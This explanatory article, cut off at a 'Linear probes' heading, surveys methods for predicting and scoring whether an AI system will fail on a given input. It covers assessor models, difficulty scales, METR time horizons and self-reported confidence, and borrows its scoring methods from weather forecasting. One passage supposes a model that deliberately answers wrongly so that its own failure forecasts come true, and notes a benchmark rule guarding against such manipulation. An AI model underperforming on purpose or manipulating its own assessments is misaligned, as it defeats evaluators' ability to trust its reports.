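# How to score predictors of whether an AI system will fail on a given input

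## What a failure predictor is and how weather forecasting bears on it

A failure predictor takes a single input meant for a particular AI system and gives a probability that the system will get it wrong. A software company might use one to decide which bug reports go to an AI agent and which go to a programmer. Weather services also need to grade the probabilities they issue. The US National Weather Service began issuing chances of rain nationwide in 1965, and meteorologists have since developed many methods for checking such forecasts.

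Failure predictors are useful because current AI models have powerful abilities but still make basic blunders, and the line between what they can and cannot do is irregular. This is commonly called "jagged intelligence" (Bhatia, 2026, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*). Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time, and the best model scores 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). People are also poor at predicting these blunders. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people predicting the performance of GPT-4, a model from 2023, did only slightly better than chance.

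### One question, three predictions

The system is the AI model or agent that might fail, including its prompts and tools, so the same model with a calculator counts as a different system. An instance is one input or task. The outcome is 1 if the system fails on the instance and 0 if it succeeds.

Suppose a language model without a calculator is asked how many days lie between 17 March 2019 and 4 November 2023. The correct answer is 1,693. Three common kinds of failure predictor could each estimate the probability that the model answers incorrectly. The probabilities below are invented.

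An assessor is a separate model that learns from the system's past results. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the idea in *Training on the Test Set* and proposed that every deployed AI system come with its own assessor. The assessor sees the date question but no answer to it. If the system got about two thirds of similar questions right in the past, the assessor might output a success probability of 0.65. The failure probability is one minus that, or 0.35, though papers often give only the success probability.

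A difficulty estimate starts from the question instead. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each instance on 18 scales of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, and rate each system on matching scales of ability. In their small illustration, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the task demands level 4 of the second ability, which the system has only at level 2. The date question might demand level 3 in quantitative reasoning from a system whose ability is just above 3. A curve fitted to earlier results would convert that small margin into a failure probability of, say, 0.40.

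Stated confidence comes from the system itself. If the user asks for a percentage along with the answer, the output might be "1,692 days, 95 percent sure", which amounts to a failure probability of 0.05.

The answer is off by one, so the outcome is 1. This doesn't show that the stated confidence was worthless, since about one in twenty instances given a failure probability of 0.05 should fail, and this may be one of them. The difficulty estimate came closest on this instance, but that also proves little, because it takes a long run of instances to tell a good predictor from a lucky one.

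The predictions also come at different times. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a research programme for anticipating when AI will work. It distinguishes anticipative predictors, which run before the system does, from reactive ones, which also use the system's output. The assessor and the difficulty estimate in the example are anticipative. The stated confidence came with the answer, so the user had it only after running the system.

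### Why average accuracy does not show which inputs are safe

Researchers usually describe an AI system's performance by its average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure gives no informed estimate for any single problem, even when one problem is known to be very easy and another very hard.

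The driving example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* shows that average performance isn't enough to predict when a system will fail. Six imaginary systems control self-driving cars. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5 percent, but their failures are distributed differently across two conditions, how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. System A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on fog. Both conditions are needed to explain the performance of systems C and D. For systems E and F, neither condition nor any simple combination of the two helps much.

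Suppose that self-driving systems A and E each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys, or five in eight. System A fails on the three most winding of eight roads, while system E fails on three roads that have nothing visible in common. An owner of system A can drive the three winding roads and expect no failures when the car drives the other five. An owner of system E who also drives three of the roads has no basis for choosing which three, and should still expect about two failures on the other five (five times three eighths, or 1.9).

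Pacchiardi and colleagues extend the comparison with two imaginary systems that detect pedestrians. System A works by day but often misses pedestrians at night, while system B is better on average but fails at random. They judge A safer because a human can take over after dark. That seems right when a takeover is possible and easy. If the car has to drive at night with nobody at the wheel, B is the better choice because of its higher average performance.

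System E's failures may well seem random only because nobody has found the pattern behind them, perhaps in the road markings or the angle of the sun. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines predictability relative to a family of predictors and a budget for building them, so a richer predictor can make the same system more predictable. Some unpredictability may remain however large the budget. If a system draws its answers partly by chance and gets a given question right seven times in ten, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability that it will answer that question correctly.

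### The rain forecast, and where the parallel breaks

A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain in Tulsa on Tuesday has the same form as a failure prediction. The atmosphere corresponds to the AI system, the city and day to the instance, and rain to failure. The outcome is either rain or no rain, and neither proves the 30 percent right or wrong. With no other information, a forecaster can use the long-run frequency of rain in Tulsa, which meteorologists call climatology. The counterpart for an AI system is the base rate, the share of instances on which the system fails.

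Predicting AI failures is similar enough to forecasting the weather that the methods for scoring forecasts carry over almost unchanged, and *Forecast verification*, a guide by working meteorologists, recommends them for other fields. But an AI system is harder to study than the atmosphere.

One difference is that the climate is more stable than an AI system. Hamill and Whitaker's *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs* develops a theory for correcting today's rain forecast using similar past forecasts. The theory assumes a stable climate and an unlimited archive of past dates for which someone has rerun the forecasting model. An AI developer may replace its system several times a year, and the record of the old version's failures then describes a system nobody runs any more. However, each day's weather happens only once, whereas anyone can give an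 AI system the same question fifty times and count the failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats performance on a question as a success rate for this reason, and notes that estimating the rate precisely takes many costly runs.

Users also choose which tasks to give an AI system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that people often hold back queries when they expect poor results. Once users learn that a system is bad at dates, they may stop asking it about them, and its failure rate will fall even though the system has not changed. If users come to trust the system more and bring it harder work, its failure rate can rise. In weather forecasting, by contrast, people's reactions to a forecast do not change the weather.

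Unlike a weather forecaster, a failure predictor can be the same model whose performance it forecasts. This can help: *LLMs Encode Their Failures* shows that a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question, contain an estimate of its own success before it starts to answer. But a model that forecasts its own performance can also make its forecasts come true. A system that gave itself a 100 percent chance of failure on every question, and then answered every question wrongly, would have a perfect forecasting record. PredictaBoard, the benchmark that Pacchiardi and colleagues built for comparing assessors, guards against this by scoring the system's performance together with the quality of the predictions. It also bars assessors from using the system's output, partly so that the system cannot manipulate them, though they may use its activations.

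### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties matter most in a set of probability forecasts. Calibration means that the probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 40 percent of the instances given a failure probability of 0.4 should fail. Discrimination is the ability to give failures higher probabilities than successes. A predictor can have either property without the other, as five invented instances show.

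| Instance | Outcome | Flat predictor | Ranking predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | failure | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | success | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 4 | success | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | success | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The flat predictor gives 0.40 every time, and two of the five instances are failures, so its calibration is perfect. It has no discrimination, and a user who can afford to check only two answers learns nothing from it about which two. The ranking predictor puts both failures above all three successes, which is perfect discrimination. Its average forecast is 0.85, however, against an observed failure rate of 0.40, and a user who took its numbers literally would trust the system with almost nothing. (Five instances are far too few to establish either property in practice.)

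Real forecasts are rarely perfectly calibrated, and calibration can be good in one part of the range and bad in another. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States with the rain that fell. When The Weather Channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time, but same-day forecasts from 40 to 90 percent were well calibrated. Calibration also need not get worse when forecasting gets harder. Bickel and Kim note that a 30 percent forecast should come true 30 percent of the time whether it is for the next hour or the next year.

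Research on AI agents has also adopted calibration and discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures both on the confidence that agents report. It measures calibration because poor calibration leads users to trust too much or defer needlessly, and discrimination because it lets users set a threshold for accepting an answer. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also groups the two under predictability. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration alone, while these works use it for a much wider set of qualities that includes consistency and robustness.

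### The joint distribution

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) derives both calibration and discrimination from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which is a table of how often each forecast occurred together with each outcome. *Forecast verification* gives the smallest possible example, a made-up year of yes-or-no rain forecasts.

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
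|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The rows of the table show what followed each forecast. Rain fell on 82 of the 120 days with a rain forecast (68 percent) and on 23 of the other 245 (9 percent). Calibration concerns these row percentages. Murphy and Winkler call this reading the calibration-refinement factorization, where "refinement" refers to how often the forecaster used each forecast. The columns show which forecasts came before each outcome. The forecaster had predicted rain before 78 percent of the rainy days and 15 percent of the dry ones, and discrimination is the gap between those two figures. This reading, together with the base rate of 105 rainy days in 365, is the likelihood-base rate factorization. Either factorization is enough to rebuild the whole table.

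A single score leaves out some of the information in the table. The forecasts in the table were right on 304 days, or 83 percent. A very different forecaster, who never raised a false alarm but missed 61 of the 105 rainy days, would also be right on 304 days. Finer scores for probabilities, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome), lose information too. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, found this problem with 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. Two computer products had almost the same average error, 3.35 and 3.38 degrees Fahrenheit. But the full table showed that when one of them forecast a cooling of about 5 degrees, the temperature stayed roughly the same more than half the time.

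The full table needs a lot of data. A failure predictor that rounds to the nearest tenth has 11 possible forecasts and two possible outcomes, so its table has 22 cells. Comparing two such predictors on the same instances requires 242 cells. The table also leaves out the order of events, a limit Brooks and Doswell acknowledge by writing that it holds all the "non-time-dependent" information about forecast quality. This omission is often harmless for weather, but a table that pools instances from before and after a new release of an AI system can show good overall results without accurately describing either version.

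### Consistency, quality and value

All of this concerns how well forecasts match outcomes, which is only one way a forecast can be good. Murphy (1993) distinguished three in *What is a good forecast?* Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit people gain by using the forecasts to make decisions.

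Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects both the quality and the value of forecasts. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment, and Brooks and Doswell set consistency aside in their study because they had no access to those judgments. The issue hardly arises for an assessor, since there is no private belief behind its output. It does arise for a system's stated confidence, because the system may output 95 percent while its activations indicate a much lower figure. Researchers can compare the two, which they cannot do with a meteorologist, although it is a stretch to call a pattern of activations a belief.

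A forecast's quality and its value differ more often than one might expect. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but helps almost nobody. It also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. The model would do poorly on most standard scores, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast. According to Murphy, the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and better quality may not even mean more value unless one considers the different aspects of quality separately. Suppose a firm sends every answer with a predicted failure probability above 0.30 to a human checker. A new predictor that correctly lowers a thousand forecasts from 0.05 to 0.02 has better quality, but the firm will still check the same answers.

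## Predictors built from outside: assessor models and difficulty estimates

Assessors and difficulty estimates both rely on records of past results, and neither needs to run the system on the new input.

### How to build an assessor

Suppose a firm wants to know which questions about dates its language model will get wrong. It collects a few thousand with known answers, runs the model on them, and records 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one.

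Models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so anyone building an assessor has to decide whether "failure" means failing once or failing every time. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 programming tasks that a coding agent had tried about five times each. The agent failed every attempt on 32.5 percent of the tasks, but the average failure rate for a single attempt was 40.7 percent. An assessor that predicts whether at least one attempt will succeed is therefore too optimistic for someone who runs the agent once.

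Next, the firm turns each question into features, which are numbers that a statistical model can use. A short program can compute simple ones, such as the number of words, the number of years between the dates and whether a 29 February falls between them. The firm can also use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Or the firm can skip this step and fine-tune a small language model, which means training it further, to predict pass or fail from the raw questions. Handmade features take little computation and are easy to interpret, but someone has to invent new ones for each kind of task. Embeddings and fine-tuned models work on any text, but they make it harder to find out why a question got a high failure probability.

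The firm then fits a classifier, which converts features into a probability. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Are the dates more than a year apart?" The choice can matter a good deal. On their programming tasks, Al-Haque and Johnson got an AUROC of 0.750 with logistic regression and 0.863 with a random forest. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure got a higher failure probability than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

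The firm has to test the assessor on questions left out of the training data. If the record covers several models or versions of the prompt, every copy of a question must go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the assessor can do well on a test question just because another model's result on it was in the training data.

After that, when a new question arrives, the firm computes its features, gets a failure probability from the assessor and uses it to decide whether to run the model.

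### An early case: cleaning up data

In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues built what they believed was the first assessor for language models. The models had to convert messy data, such as dates, names and phone numbers, into a standard format after seeing up to ten worked examples in the prompt. The 26 models were four sizes of GPT-3 (from 2020) and 22 Google models, and one assessor covered them all. The assessor was a random forest of 100 trees, and its features were mostly yes-or-no facts about the text, such as whether it contained a digit or an @ sign.

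Zhou and colleagues compared the assessor with the probability that GPT-3 gave to its own output. The assessor's AUROC was 0.916 and GPT-3's was 0.929, so a predictor that never ran GPT-3 ranked the instances almost as well as GPT-3 did after answering. The assessor's Brier score was worse, at 0.135 against 0.110 (lower is better). About three quarters of that gap came from poor calibration. They suggest recalibrating the assessor, which means remapping its probabilities to match observed frequencies.

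They also tried saving money by skipping any instance with a predicted success probability below 1 percent. This rule skipped 5,340 instances, a little over a fifth of the total. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, which was 46 percent of all its failures, so the rule lost only 226 correct answers. Running the assessor takes about 1,450 simple comparisons, far less computation than running a model with billions of parameters. The rule worked well even though the assessor's probabilities were too low. GPT-3 had succeeded on 4.2 percent of the skipped instances, more than four times the highest probability the assessor had given any of them.

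The test was also easy in that the assessor's features revealed how many worked examples a prompt contained. The largest GPT-3 model got 56 percent of answers right with one example and almost 90 percent with ten. Some of the assessor's high AUROC therefore probably came from separating prompts with few examples from prompts with many, which doesn't help a user who always gives three.

### Predicting which bugs an agent can fix

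The coding agent in Al-Haque and Johnson's study used the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. For each task, it received a software repository and a problem description, and had to write a change that passed the tests. The researchers computed 54 features in three groups, describing the reference solution, the repository and the wording of the request. They fitted assessors with different groups of features to predict whether any attempt would succeed.

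| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Reference solution | 0.846 |
| Repository and wording | 0.839 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The most useful features were the number of lines that the reference solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. These features are useful to someone designing a benchmark, who has the reference solution. A programmer deciding whether to hand a bug to the agent has only the repository and the request, and so cannot compute them.

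The AUROC of 0.839 without the solution is almost as high, but it may not hold for unfamiliar repositories. The tasks came from 1,553 repositories, about 29 tasks each, and the researchers split them at random by task, so most test tasks probably came from a repository that was also in the training data. A combination of features such as the number of files and folders could identify the repository, and the assessor would then in effect look up how often the agent had failed on it before. That would still help a firm whose agent works on the same code all year, but it would be of little use on a new project.

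The poor result for wording also needs careful interpretation, because the features were grammatical measures, such as pronouns per sentence, that leave out what the request is about. A request to fix a typo and a request to fix a rare timing error might have the same grammar.

### What an assessor should learn to predict

Many systems succeed or fail by degrees, and an assessor can predict how well they will do. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to forecast each household's consumption and wants to predict the squared error of each forecast. The obvious approach is to train the assessor on past squared errors. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) tested whether it is better to train on a different measure of error and then convert the predictions to squared error.

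An assessor often predicts one measure of error better when it is trained on a different one. In one study, researchers trained many small models on 20 datasets, half for predicting quantities and half for predicting categories, and then trained assessors on the results. For quantities, the best measure to train on was a "logistic" error that levels off as mistakes get very large. Assessors trained on it predicted squared error better than assessors trained on squared error itself. For categories, the best measure was the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. On 8 of 10 datasets, training on it predicted the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, better than training on the quadratic score itself.

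The researchers suggest that when the assessor learns from squared errors, a few huge errors, mostly due to chance, dominate the training. The problem may be the reverse with categories, where confident mistakes are rare and the logarithm gives them more weight.

This advice has a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judged the assessors by rank correlation, which measures whether the predictions are in the right order but not whether they are the right size. Converting a prediction from one error measure to another can easily get the size wrong. If a household's absolute error is equally likely to be 1 or 3, a good assessor predicts 2, and squaring that gives 4, but the average squared error is 5. The advice also doesn't apply to pass-or-fail results, because switching measures only relabels the two outcomes. It could matter for graded results, such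 as the share of tests that a program passes, although the systems in the study were decision-tree models for tabular data, not language models.

### Judging the examples in a prompt

An assessor can also help choose the prompt. Language models often do better with a few solved examples in the prompt, but the choice of examples matters a great deal. Most methods search for the best set for each query. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead pick sets at random and use an assessor to judge whether each will work.

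To get training data, they ran the language model on each training query with many random sets of examples and recorded the successes. They sorted the queries into four difficulty levels by the share of successes and trained a small model, the router, to predict the level from the query alone. For each of the three easier levels, they also trained a separate judge to predict whether the model will answer a given query correctly with a given set of examples.

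When a new query arrives, the router picks a level, and the judge for that level checks random sets until one passes a threshold or a fixed number of tries runs out. A few tries are often enough. If 30 percent of random sets work for a query, at least one of five will work with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If no set passes, or if the router puts the query in the hardest level, the method uses a random set and attaches a warning, which is a simple failure prediction.

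On five text-classification benchmarks, Llama 3-8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 73.3 percent with one random set of examples and 77.6 percent with this method. The method was up to 23 times faster than rival methods. These results show that the judges are good enough to pick better examples, but not that their probabilities are calibrated, since a judge that was too optimistic about every set could make the same choices with a higher threshold. The method is not entirely external, because the judge for the hardest queries it handles uses the language model's own internal numbers.

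### Difficulty and ability on one scale

An assessor for one system learns nothing from the successes and failures of other systems. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, offers a way to use them. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty. In the simplest version, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the gap between the two:

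P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a system has an ability of 1 and an instance has a difficulty of 2, ability minus difficulty is −1. The probability of success is 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27, and the failure probability is 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, both probabilities are 0.5. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged.

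The abilities and difficulties come from a table that shows which systems solved which instances. Suppose three systems have known abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and only the strongest solved a task. The best-fitting difficulty makes the three predicted success probabilities add up to 1, the number of observed successes. That difficulty is about 1.8, which gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.55. If two systems had solved the task, its difficulty would be about 0.2.

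A difficulty can be fitted only for instances that some system has already tried. A new task has no results to match, so every difficulty fits equally well. This seriously limits fitted difficulty as a failure predictor, because users mostly want to know about new tasks.

The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hard for all systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes two self-driving systems, one that performs poorly on winding roads and one that performs poorly in fog. The Rasch model could not represent both, because whichever condition it rated as harder, it would be wrong about one of the systems.

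### Estimating the difficulty of new tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a task's features to predict how difficult it will be for coding agents, even if no agent has tried it. They first fit an ordinary Rasch model to public results to estimate the difficulty of each task that agents have tried. They then fit a ridge regression, which predicts difficulty as a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise in the data too closely. For a new task, they compute the features, predict the difficulty and put it into the Rasch formula with the agent's known ability.

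Their features are an embedding of the task's text and a language model's grades of the task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. The 18 demand scales of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues are a more general version of these questions. The table gives the AUROC on held-out tasks for four coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Difficulty predicted from features | Difficulty fitted to actual results |
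|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The first column of scores comes from predicting each agent's average success rate on every task. This beats 0.5 only because the data include strong and weak agents, and it cannot tell which tasks a given agent will fail. The last column is a ceiling because its difficulties come from data that include the results it predicts. The high ceiling suggests that one number per task describes coding agents fairly well, despite the earlier worry that it might not. Features close 54 percent of the gap between the first column and the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, 41 percent on SWE-bench Pro, 35 percent on GSO (making programs faster), and 30 percent on Terminal-Bench (work in a computer terminal).

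Like Al-Haque and Johnson, these researchers used reference solutions, along with the tests and the state of the repository. On SWE-bench Verified, rubric grades based on all the inputs gave an AUROC of 0.845, and dropping the solution lowered it only to 0.833. The text of the request adds a modest amount in both studies. Grades based on the problem statement alone raised AUROC from a baseline of 0.718 to 0.786, while wording raised it from 0.5 to 0.599 in Al-Haque and Johnson's study.

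The predictions get worse on a benchmark that was not used for fitting. After fitting on the other three benchmarks, the best AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

The method also treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. This makes it possible to predict results for new pairings of model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for new pairings was 0.930, close to the ceiling of 0.949. But the method has no basis for a prediction if the model or the scaffold is new.

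The main cost of building these predictors is collecting results. Running an agent once on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. Public leaderboards supply many results for free, and a user with a new agent needs far fewer than 500 tasks to estimate its ability. In a test with 30 held-out agents, different ways of choosing tasks gave similar estimates after about 40 tasks.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

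Another way to rate a new task is to ask how long it would take a person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, does this for software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve for each agent that predicts the probability of success from the time a human expert would need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

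log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted for each agent. This is closely related to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of the fitted difficulty. The human time at which P equals 0.5 is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a b of 0.6. On a task that takes a person 1 hour, the right side of the equation is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the failure probability is 0.23. On a 16-hour task, the failure probability is 0.77. The horizon for 80 percent success is about 48 minutes. An engineer who can guess how long a job would take a person can therefore get a failure probability without features or embeddings.

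A curve fitted to one version of an agent soon goes out of date, because METR's horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 showed horizons doubling about every 129 days since 2023.

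The figures for long tasks are very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is partly because measuring how long people take is expensive. METR usually has about four engineers attempt each task, but for tasks of a day or more it often has to estimate the time instead. In January, METR (2026) reported that only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take 8 hours or longer had measured human times. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the times might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30 percent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely affect the doubling time.

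Noise of this kind is less of a problem for predicting failures than for measuring progress. Rough time estimates make the fitted curve flatter, which pulls its predictions towards 50 percent. If the estimates for new tasks are equally rough, the flatter curve is correct. But a curve fitted to careful measurements would make predictions that are too confident if it were then used with an engineer's quick guess.

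Human time is sometimes a poor guide to what is hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range, knowing that one task takes a person ten times as long as another gives almost no information about which one an AI will fail. Their curves, which allow for the flat stretch, predicted held-out results better than the kind of curve METR uses on all 12 measures.

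They also looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If success depended only on how long the task takes a human and on luck, all the attempts should agree in about 60 percent of cases, but they agreed in 83 percent. So when the curve gives a failure probability of 0.5, the tasks of that length are often a mixture of ones the model nearly always solves and ones it nearly always fails. A predictor with more information about the task could tell many of them apart.

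Human time may be still less useful outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in questions about videos, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of paid work. METR has since widened its suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the horizon measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one judgment task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Two jobs that each take a person a week can therefore have very different failure probabilities if one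 is mostly coding and the other mostly judgment.

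## Predictors drawn from the system itself: stated confidence, token probabilities and activations

A firm with no record of a system's past results can still ask the system how likely it is to be right. Other methods estimate this probability without relying on what the system writes about itself. Which method to use depends partly on whether the firm needs the prediction before the system answers, since some methods require the answer, and partly on how much access the firm has to the model. Many of the best models are closed, meaning the developer runs them as a service and outsiders cannot see their internals.

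| Method | Needs an answer first? | Works on closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage along with the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for a percentage before the answer | No | Yes |
| Read the probability of "true" for a proposed answer | Yes | Only if the provider reveals token probabilities |
| Train the model to estimate whether it will know | No | Only for the developer |
| Measure agreement among repeated answers | Yes, several | Yes |
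| Fit a linear probe to activations | No | Only for the developer |

### Asking for a percentage

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and had each model write the programs in a separate run. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' forecasts had an AUROC above 0.5. Newer and larger models did not generally have a higher AUROC, although among the Claude models it rose with capability.

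The researchers had to switch off reasoning, the text that many models write to themselves before they reply, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its "advance" forecast. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well a model forecasts when it can reason first. Leaving reasoning on may improve the forecast, but producing it may then take most of the computation needed to answer.

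Stated confidence often fails to rank answers because it hardly varies. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), 97.7 percent of the ratings from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, were at the ceiling, and their AUROC was 0.554. Stated confidence may also reflect whether a model will choose to answer or abstain more than whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested this in reasoning models and found that confidence was more closely tied to the later choice in 14 of 16 tests.

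### Asking about effort and ability

Other questions can predict failure better than asking about confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 38 tasks in eight domains. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals. The list comes from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate situations. The model always rated confidence last so that it would not influence the other ratings.

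Ratings of effort and ability usually ranked failures best, with high effort treated as a sign of failure. The table shows the best single rating's improvement in AUROC over confidence, in percentage points.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open-source | 8.4 | 8.9 |

Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results inflates these gains a little. But effort was the best rating so often that luck is unlikely to be the main reason. Effort did best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on recall tasks. That makes sense, because recalling a fact takes little effort whether or not the fact is right.

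The researchers also report that effort was better calibrated than confidence, but this result is harder to interpret. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not a stated probability of success, so they had to rescale the ratings to treat them as probabilities. In practice, a user would need a record of past results, as an assessor does, to fit a curve from effort ratings to observed failure rates. With such a record, a user could also learn how to combine the ratings. A simple average of all seven scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower in AUROC than confidence alone, while a combination learned from results scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher.

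All these ratings came after the answer. In another test, models first reflected on a hard question and could then decline to answer it. Claude got 28.2 percent right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2 percent after reflecting on confidence and 39.4 percent after reflecting on effort. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 52.4 to 53.0 percent because it was poor at choosing which questions to skip.

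### The probability of "true" and the probability of knowing

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used these probabilities to forecast whether a model's answer was correct without asking it to state a number. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gave to "(A)" is called P(True).

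Their largest model had 52 billion parameters. With 20 solved examples in the prompt, its P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, but without examples it tended to stay close to 50 percent. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped more with short answers than with long ones, such as programs. Training on human feedback upset the calibration of the model's token probabilities, although a single adjustment that flattened the probabilities largely repaired it. Today's models get much more of this kind of training, so the 2022 results may not carry over. Some providers do not reveal token probabilities, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the Claude models as an example.

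Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to forecast success from the question alone, and called this forecast P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, where the forecasts were far too low. Training on that task as well raised the AUROC there to 0.853.

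P(IK), short for "probability that I know", measures how likely a model is to answer correctly, even if it succeeds by guessing. For example, if a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a random guess is right about three times in four. P(IK) should therefore be about 0.75 even for a model that does not know what "composite" means, and this is the right value for predicting failures.

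### Linear probes

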